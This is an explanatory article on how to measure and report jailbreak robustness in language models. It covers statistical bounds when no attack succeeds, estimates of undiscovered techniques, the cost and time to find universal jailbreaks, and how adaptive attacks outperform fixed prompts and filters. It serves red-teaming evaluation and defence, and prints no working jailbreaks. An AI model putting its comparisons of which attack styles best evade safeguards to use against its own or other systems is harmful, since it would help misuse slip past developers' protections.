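But suppose 270 of those attempts used role-play and only 30 used encoding. The upper bounds on the success rate are then 1.1% for role-play and 10% for encoding. If encoding worked 10% of the time, an attacker who used only encoding would have an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. So all 300 attempts could fail even if the model is quite easy to break.

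The attempts also have to be independent. If ten people make 30 attempts each, and each person either knows a technique that works or doesn't, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 300. The exact bound for ten attempts is 26%, so up to about a quarter of similar people might be able to break the model.

FAR.AI's leaderboard illustrates what a negative result can support. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 were chosen by an expert, and found no universal one. By the 3/*n* rule, at most 0.3% of random combinations would be universal for either model. The combinations were spread evenly over 23 core strategies, so each strategy had about 43 random ones, and the bound for a single strategy is about 7%. Many combinations share building blocks, so the true bounds are probably looser.

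The estimate that a universal jailbreak would cost over $14,200 to find comes from the same rule. The researchers calculated what an attacker would have to spend if the candidates had included about three universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the same estimate for biology, where the test also found no universal jailbreaks for them. The four equal figures reflect how much testing the researchers did, and the models could still differ greatly in how well they resist biological misuse.

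An automated judge can also miss successes. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 23.6% of the replies that human labellers marked as successful. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses must be uneven, since the judge found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models, but it may have rejected some that were universal. After a second review, the labellers found no successful jailbreaks in 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate on well-protected models is unknown.

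FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says the researchers deliberately held back some attacks.

### Estimating techniques that nobody has found

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many species they missed in a survey, and the same arithmetic could be applied to jailbreak techniques. The Chao1 formula estimates the total as

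*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

Here *S* is the number of species seen, *f*₁ is the number seen exactly once, and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If many species were seen only once, there are probably others that were not seen at all.

Suppose testers have seen 40 techniques, 12 of them once and six twice. The formula estimates a total of 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

Copying breaks the assumption that each sighting is independent. Suppose six of the 12 techniques seen once appear on a forum, and one reader tries each of them. The testers have now seen six techniques once and 12 twice, so the estimated total drops to 40 + 6²/(2 × 12) = 41.5. The estimated number of undiscovered techniques falls from 12 to 1.5, even though no one has found a new technique.

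Testers could reduce this problem by counting only people who found a technique independently, before anyone shared it. They would also have to agree on what counts as a separate technique, because counting every rewording as new would add many techniques seen only once and make the estimate too high. Even with good data, Chao1 gives only a minimum for the number of techniques. If attackers withhold their best jailbreaks, testers will almost never see them, so the formula can't account for them.

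### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Davies works, measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes the two models that took Davies's team about ten minutes and more than seven hours, a 40-fold difference. It doesn't name the models, but adds that both attacks were aimed at biological misuse. AISI requires a jailbreak to work reliably and give answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By the time of the report, it had found such a jailbreak for every system it had tested.

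The factor of 40 reflects public knowledge as well as the models, because the first attack was already public, while AISI had to develop the second. If somebody published the second jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes. But AISI's experts had presumably gained experience by the second test, so the comparison could understate how much the safeguards had improved.

How long a single search takes also depends a lot on chance. If finding a jailbreak were as random as waiting for a rare event, a search that took seven hours would be compatible with an average of anywhere from two hours to about 280. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric".

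According to the trends report, open-weight models take about as little time to jailbreak as the less protected commercial ones. According to a summary of Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to break than closed systems. More capable models weren't much harder to attack. In a comparison using attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference in robustness to how much developers invest in safeguards.

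AISI had listed no newer edition of the trends report by late October 2026, but more recent evidence is available for GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for the model, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find any on GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI tested earlier versions and its experts could develop new attacks.

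Money seems a more objective measure than hours, but it depends just as much on what the tester assumes about the attacker. Grok 4.5 has at least three prices for a universal jailbreak in cyberattacks, all from the same project:

- $24 in FAR.AI's announcement, apparently the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found
- $206 for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it unless at least four work, and tests the rest on about 100
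- $954 for an attacker who skips the short test and tries every candidate on about 100 requests

The second and third figures also correct for near-duplicates. Suppose ten working jailbreaks are equally good, each uses three building blocks, and any two jailbreaks have two blocks in common. Each pair then uses four different blocks, so its overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is 10²/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8, where 90 is the number of ordered pairs. An attacker looking for a first success has far fewer than ten separate chances, so the researchers multiply the estimated cost by 10/1.8, or about 5.5. Their ranking of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions they tried.

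### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test sends every model the same attacks, so its results are easy to reproduce and compare, but developers may have already blocked those attacks. In tests by Chu and colleagues, the three popular JailbreakChat prompts succeeded at most 2% of the time on Meta's Llama 3, while three methods that revise a prompt using feedback from the model succeeded 41% to 51% of the time. A test that used only the popular prompts would have made Llama 3 look almost impossible to jailbreak.

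But that gap exaggerates the benefit of adapting. Llama 3 answered 39% of the forbidden questions when asked directly, so the adaptive methods added only 2 to 12 percentage points. The popular prompts made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered, presumably because it had learned to recognise those prompts.

Adaptive methods also held up better against added defences. One automated search that started from a handwritten prompt had an average success rate of 87% across the nine models, but a single filter reduced that to zero. Two methods that wrote new prompts in response to the model's replies stayed above 15% against all eight defences that Chu and colleagues tested. Testing the filter only against the first method would have made it look completely effective.

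The same gap exists on newer models such as Claude Fable 5, which resisted fixed templates far better than it resisted a search that revised its prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues excluded this technique, and all others that learn from the target's replies, from the first version of their test. They found no universal jailbreaks on the two strongest models, so that result applies only to attackers who don't adapt.

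An attacker can gain a lot from experience even without adapting. The 500 expert-guided jailbreaks came from one experienced red-teamer, who chose the combinations in advance and didn't tailor them to any model. On Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were, compared with 1.8%. But both methods found much the same weak points. Their rankings of the ten model-domain pairs by success rate had a correlation of 0.93. A low-effort random test can apparently show where a weak model is weakest, even though it greatly understates how often a skilled attacker would succeed there.

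Developers use fixed tests to check that old jailbreaks haven't started working again. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds matter because a model can pass a fixed test by recognising attacks it has seen.

On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Sol, but the two results measure different things. OpenAI reports refusals as an improvement in the model itself, whereas FAR.AI tested the public service, which blocked most cyber requests before the model could answer. A reply that isn't a refusal may also be useless to an attacker, and a jailbreak that works on 41% of requests, the share Sol didn't refuse, wouldn't count as universal.

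### What an evaluation should publish

A reader needs more than a success rate to tell whether a model is robust or its testers were looking in the wrong places.

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Attempts and successes for each family | Recalculate the average for another mix of attacks, and find the 3/*n* bound for each family |
| Number of attackers, their skill and the time they spent | Judge whether a novice or a specialist would do as well |
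| What the attackers knew and shared | Tell independent discoveries from copies |
| The stopping rule | Check whether the success rate is biased |
| Dates, model versions and active filters | Tell whether the result still applies |
| The judge's error rates | Estimate how many successes the test missed |

The rule for when to stop testing can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and testers stop at the first success and report one divided by the number of attempts. Their reported rate will average about 8%, because a lucky success on the first or second attempt counts as 100% or 50%. Testers could instead fix the number of attempts beforehand, or continue until the estimate is precise enough. AISI has released optstop, a tool for the second approach, which gives more computing time to results that are still uncertain.

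Dates matter because attacks and defenses both keep changing. The detector, for example, missed more jailbreaks each month until researchers retrained it. The filters matter because they can account for nearly all of the measured robustness. When Timm and colleagues sent Claude Fable 5 their forbidden requests without a jailbreak, its service blocked every one before the model replied, so the test didn't measure how the model would behave if an attacker got past the filters.

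Counting jailbreaks also gives minor and serious ones equal weight. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system could help distinguish them. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for one specific action and can't be adapted, and gets the maximum if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. These ratings cover only jailbreaks that somebody has found, so an evaluation would still have to report how hard the testers looked.

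Publishing all of this would help attackers, since someone with few attempts could use a list of success rates by family to decide where to start. The number of attempts per family reveals much less, and is enough to calculate the bounds when no attempt succeeded. Timm and colleagues published their overall results but redacted details of the successful jailbreaks, and they offer the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers. Outsiders then have to trust those readers to notice if the testers neglected a family.
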